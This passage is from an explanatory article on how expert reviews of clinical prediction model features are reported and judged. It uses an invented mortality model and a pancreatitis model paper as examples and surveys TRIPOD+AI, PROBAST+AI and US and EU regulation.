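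Individual ratings of 30 features by five reviewers come to 150 numbers, which fit in one supplementary table. With these ratings, readers can calculate agreement however they prefer and see whether one reviewer repeatedly objected to the same kind of feature.

The report should also say whether the team wrote down beforehand what it was looking for and which answers would lead to a change.

### One claim, detail by detail

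The table uses an invented paper about a model that runs at 8 a.m. every day and predicts death in hospital from 20 features. The paper includes the statement that "experts confirmed the features were clinically plausible." Each row adds one detail, and the right-hand column gives the strongest conclusion that the details so far support.

| Detail added | Strongest conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| None | Some people the authors consider experts approved of the features overall |
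| There were three physicians, and two were authors who had picked the candidate features | One person from outside the team approved |
| They saw a ranked list of names, without directions | The outsider found the names familiar |
| They knew that the model used these features and had an AUC of 0.88 | The same, but some of the approval may be deference |
| The question was "Is this feature clinically plausible?", with yes or no as answers | The outsider could think of some link between the features and death |
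| The two authors approved all 20 features and the outsider approved 15; the paper counted majorities | The outsider could think of a link for only three-quarters of the features |
| The outsider suspected that staff fill in "last recorded ward" after 8 a.m., and knew of no evidence for the other four | The review produced one specific suspicion to check |
| Data staff found that the system overwrites the ward when a patient leaves or dies; the team removed this feature, kept the other four and retrained the model | The review found a real leak, and the team removed it |
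| On another hospital's records, as they stood at 8 a.m., the AUC was 0.74 before the change and 0.79 after it (95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.08) | The change made the model better at ranking patients at that hospital |

Each detail in the first six rows weakens the original claim by ruling out a favourable assumption that a reader might have made. The overall approval rate, 55 of 60 ratings (92%), would have hidden this. From the seventh row on, the evidence gets stronger but supports a different claim, that the review found a fault and fixing it helped. This is more useful to a hospital than knowing that three physicians found the list plausible.

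Even the full account doesn't show that the other 19 features are free of leaks, that any of them causes death, or that patients do better when staff act on the predictions. The four features without known evidence might be chance patterns or new findings.

A paper that reported all of this would look worse at first glance than one that stopped after the first sentence. When a paper omits a detail, it is therefore safest to assume the unfavourable answer, for example that the reviewers weren't blinded. Otherwise, teams benefit from leaving things out.

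The most important question to ask about a review is what the reviewers objected to and what the team did about it. If nobody objected to anything, the model may be unusually good, but more likely the review was poorly suited to revealing faults.

### Four clinicians and a pancreatitis model

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external evaluation of an interpretable machine-learning model for early prediction*, describe a model for patients with acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas. It predicts whether a patient's lungs, kidneys or circulation will newly fail within 28 days of admission. They trained it on 1,429 patients from the Boston database and tested it on 216 patients at two Chinese hospitals, 45 of whom had organ failure. The AUC in the Chinese patients was 0.837 (95% interval, 0.771 to 0.902).

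The paper says that four clinicians from the participating institutions "gave informal feedback on functionality and face validity". Face validity means that something looks reasonable on the surface. The paper adds that this was not a usability study, a simulation, or a test of how the tool fits into clinical work or affects care, and that nobody recorded how the tool affected clinicians' decisions.

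Wu and colleagues report two items on the reporting list, the number of reviewers and, roughly, their ties. They don't report the reviewers' specialties, the questions, the ratings or whether the feedback was favourable. The clinicians seem to have been commenting on the web calculator, so it isn't clear that they judged the features at all. The strongest conclusion is that four clinicians connected with the hospitals commented on a prototype. Wu and colleagues claim no more than that, so their account is thin but not misleading.

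Jia and colleagues inferred clinicians' confidence in their cancer models from a list of familiar features. That is a much stronger claim than the pancreatitis paper made, and it rests on less evidence. A reader who searched papers only for a statement that clinicians approved would wrongly rank Jia and colleagues' paper above the pancreatitis paper.

A fuller review of the pancreatitis model could have discussed the six blood measurements it uses, all taken on the first day. The table shows the average of each measurement for patients without and with later organ failure.

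| Feature | Boston: without, with | China: without, with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platelets (cells that help blood to clot), thousands per mm³ | 230, 254 | 234, 176 |
| Urea nitrogen | 25.3, 35.2 mg/dL | 7.07, 22.9 mmol/L |
| Albumin (a blood protein) | 3.30, 2.99 g/dL | 30.5, 27.9 g/L |
| White blood cells, thousands per mm³ | 13.6, 17.8 | 12.3, 14.1 |
| Clotting time (PTT), seconds | 38.1, 44.8 | 29.2, 29.1 |
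| Triglyceride-glucose index (blood fat and sugar combined) | 8.76, 8.90 | 9.28, 9.90 |

Patients whose organs failed had higher platelet counts than other patients in the Boston group but lower counts in the Chinese group, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues call platelets the principal predictor and suggest that they may reflect other illnesses or inflammation throughout the body, but they don't discuss the reversal. Doctors could explain either direction, since inflammation can raise the platelet count and severe illness can use platelets up.

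These averages don't show how the model uses platelet counts. It might predict a high risk at both ends of the range, and its AUC in China shows that the reversal didn't ruin its ranking of patients. Still, reviewers who saw the risk function next to these two pairs of averages would probably have asked which hospital's pattern the function followed.

Another question is whether the researchers converted the units. The paper's tables give urea and albumin in different units for the two countries, and its main text doesn't mention a conversion. The researchers probably did convert them before running the model. If they hadn't, every Chinese patient's albumin value would have been about ten times too high for the model, which could no longer have used albumin to tell those patients apart.

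The software that filled in the paper's missing values had access to the outcome, in both the Chinese and the Boston data. Researchers commonly do this when they develop a model, but a doctor using the calculator doesn't yet know whether the patient's organs will fail. The filled-in values for the test patients could therefore contain information about the outcome and make the AUC look too high. A list of features couldn't reveal this problem. How much it matters depends on how many values were missing.

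Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the 216 Chinese patients to choose the best of six models, set the threshold for a high-risk warning and adjust the predicted risks. They conclude that the version in the web calculator still needs testing on an independent group. A hospital deciding whether to use the calculator can learn more from this disclosure than from the four clinicians' feedback.

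### What the reporting standards ask

Wu and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting checklist for papers on prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) divides the checklist into 27 items with 52 parts. Authors should describe how they chose the initial predictors (the checklist's word for features) and whether they narrowed the list before building the model. They should also define each predictor and say how and when they measured it.

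The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) is more specific. It calls for reporting whether the initial list of predictors came from the literature, clinical experts or everything in the data, and whether the team left any out because it didn't consider them plausibly related to the outcome. Predictors should be measured no later than the moment the model is meant to run.

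If experts shaped the list of predictors before training, a paper that follows TRIPOD+AI should say so, but the checklist has no item on reviewing the finished model for plausibility. When assessing an outcome or predictor requires judgement, such as reading a scan, the paper should give the assessors' qualifications. The checklist has no equivalent item for people who judge whether the features make sense.

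A review that led the team to drop features belongs under the item covering all the steps in building the model. There is no obvious place to report a review that changed nothing, which may be one reason such reviews so often get a single sentence.

Following the checklist doesn't make a study good, and Collins and colleagues say it is not a tool for appraising quality. The pancreatitis paper, for example, reports that the software used the outcome to fill in missing values. Good reporting requires including that detail, but using the outcome this way is still a problem.

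*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging quality, 16 about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was tested. One question, included in both parts, is whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to be used. This catches some kinds of label leakage. It also matters for the pancreatitis model, which the abstract describes as predicting organ failure "at admission" from measurements taken during the first 24 hours. A blood result from the twentieth hour isn't available when the patient arrives, so the model can run as tested only at the end of the first day.

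None of the 34 questions is about whether experts reviewed the features, so a favourable review can't by itself improve a model's rating. That seems right for a tool that assesses how well a team built and tested its model. An assessor can still use what a review found, for example if a nurse reported that one of the values arrives too late.

Developers often estimate a model's performance by rebuilding it on many bootstrap samples. Another PROBAST+AI question is whether they repeated every development step each time. This is impractical when clinicians remove features by hand, because with 200 samples they would have to review 200 models. If the developers repeat only the automatic steps, the estimate doesn't account for the clinicians' choices. Teams that let clinicians remove features therefore have a particular need for test data that played no part in development.

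Guidance for organisations that buy or install models has a similar gap. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health systems and technology companies, has published testing guidance for sepsis models. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes SHAP and LIME among its methods for transparency, and suggests interviewing clinicians about how accurate and trustworthy they find the tool and how well it fits their work. A hospital could do all of this without asking anyone whether a particular feature should be in the model.

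### What the law requires

The main American and European rules require or encourage developers to disclose information about a model's inputs, but they don't require a panel of clinicians to review the features.

The US health department certifies electronic record systems. From January 2025, its HTI-1 rule, published a year earlier, required developers of certified systems to give users a set of facts about any predictive tool they supplied. These include the tool's purpose, the criteria for choosing its training data, how it was tested externally and how well it performed.

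The rule requires disclosure of whether the tool's inputs include certain kinds of information, such as race, language, sex, date of birth and social circumstances. It doesn't require a complete list of features, their importance or the direction of their effects. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so a hospital should check which version is in force before relying on them.

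Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration recommends explaining the software's inputs, logic and underlying data in plain language.

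The condition concerns what a user can review when a recommendation appears, and doesn't require anyone to have examined the whole model beforehand. The trial with deliberately biased models showed that clinicians who see an explanation for one patient often miss a fault that would be obvious on a risk function.

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency. Developers of such systems must give the organisations using them enough information to interpret the output, including details of the input data where appropriate. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. These duties concern supervising the system in use, and a developer could meet them without a plausibility review.

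The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for emergency triage systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Developers should check the current consolidated text of the Act, since many older summaries give only the original dates.

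A hospital that wants evidence of a plausibility review will therefore usually have to ask for it, for example by requiring the items on the reporting list before it buys a model.
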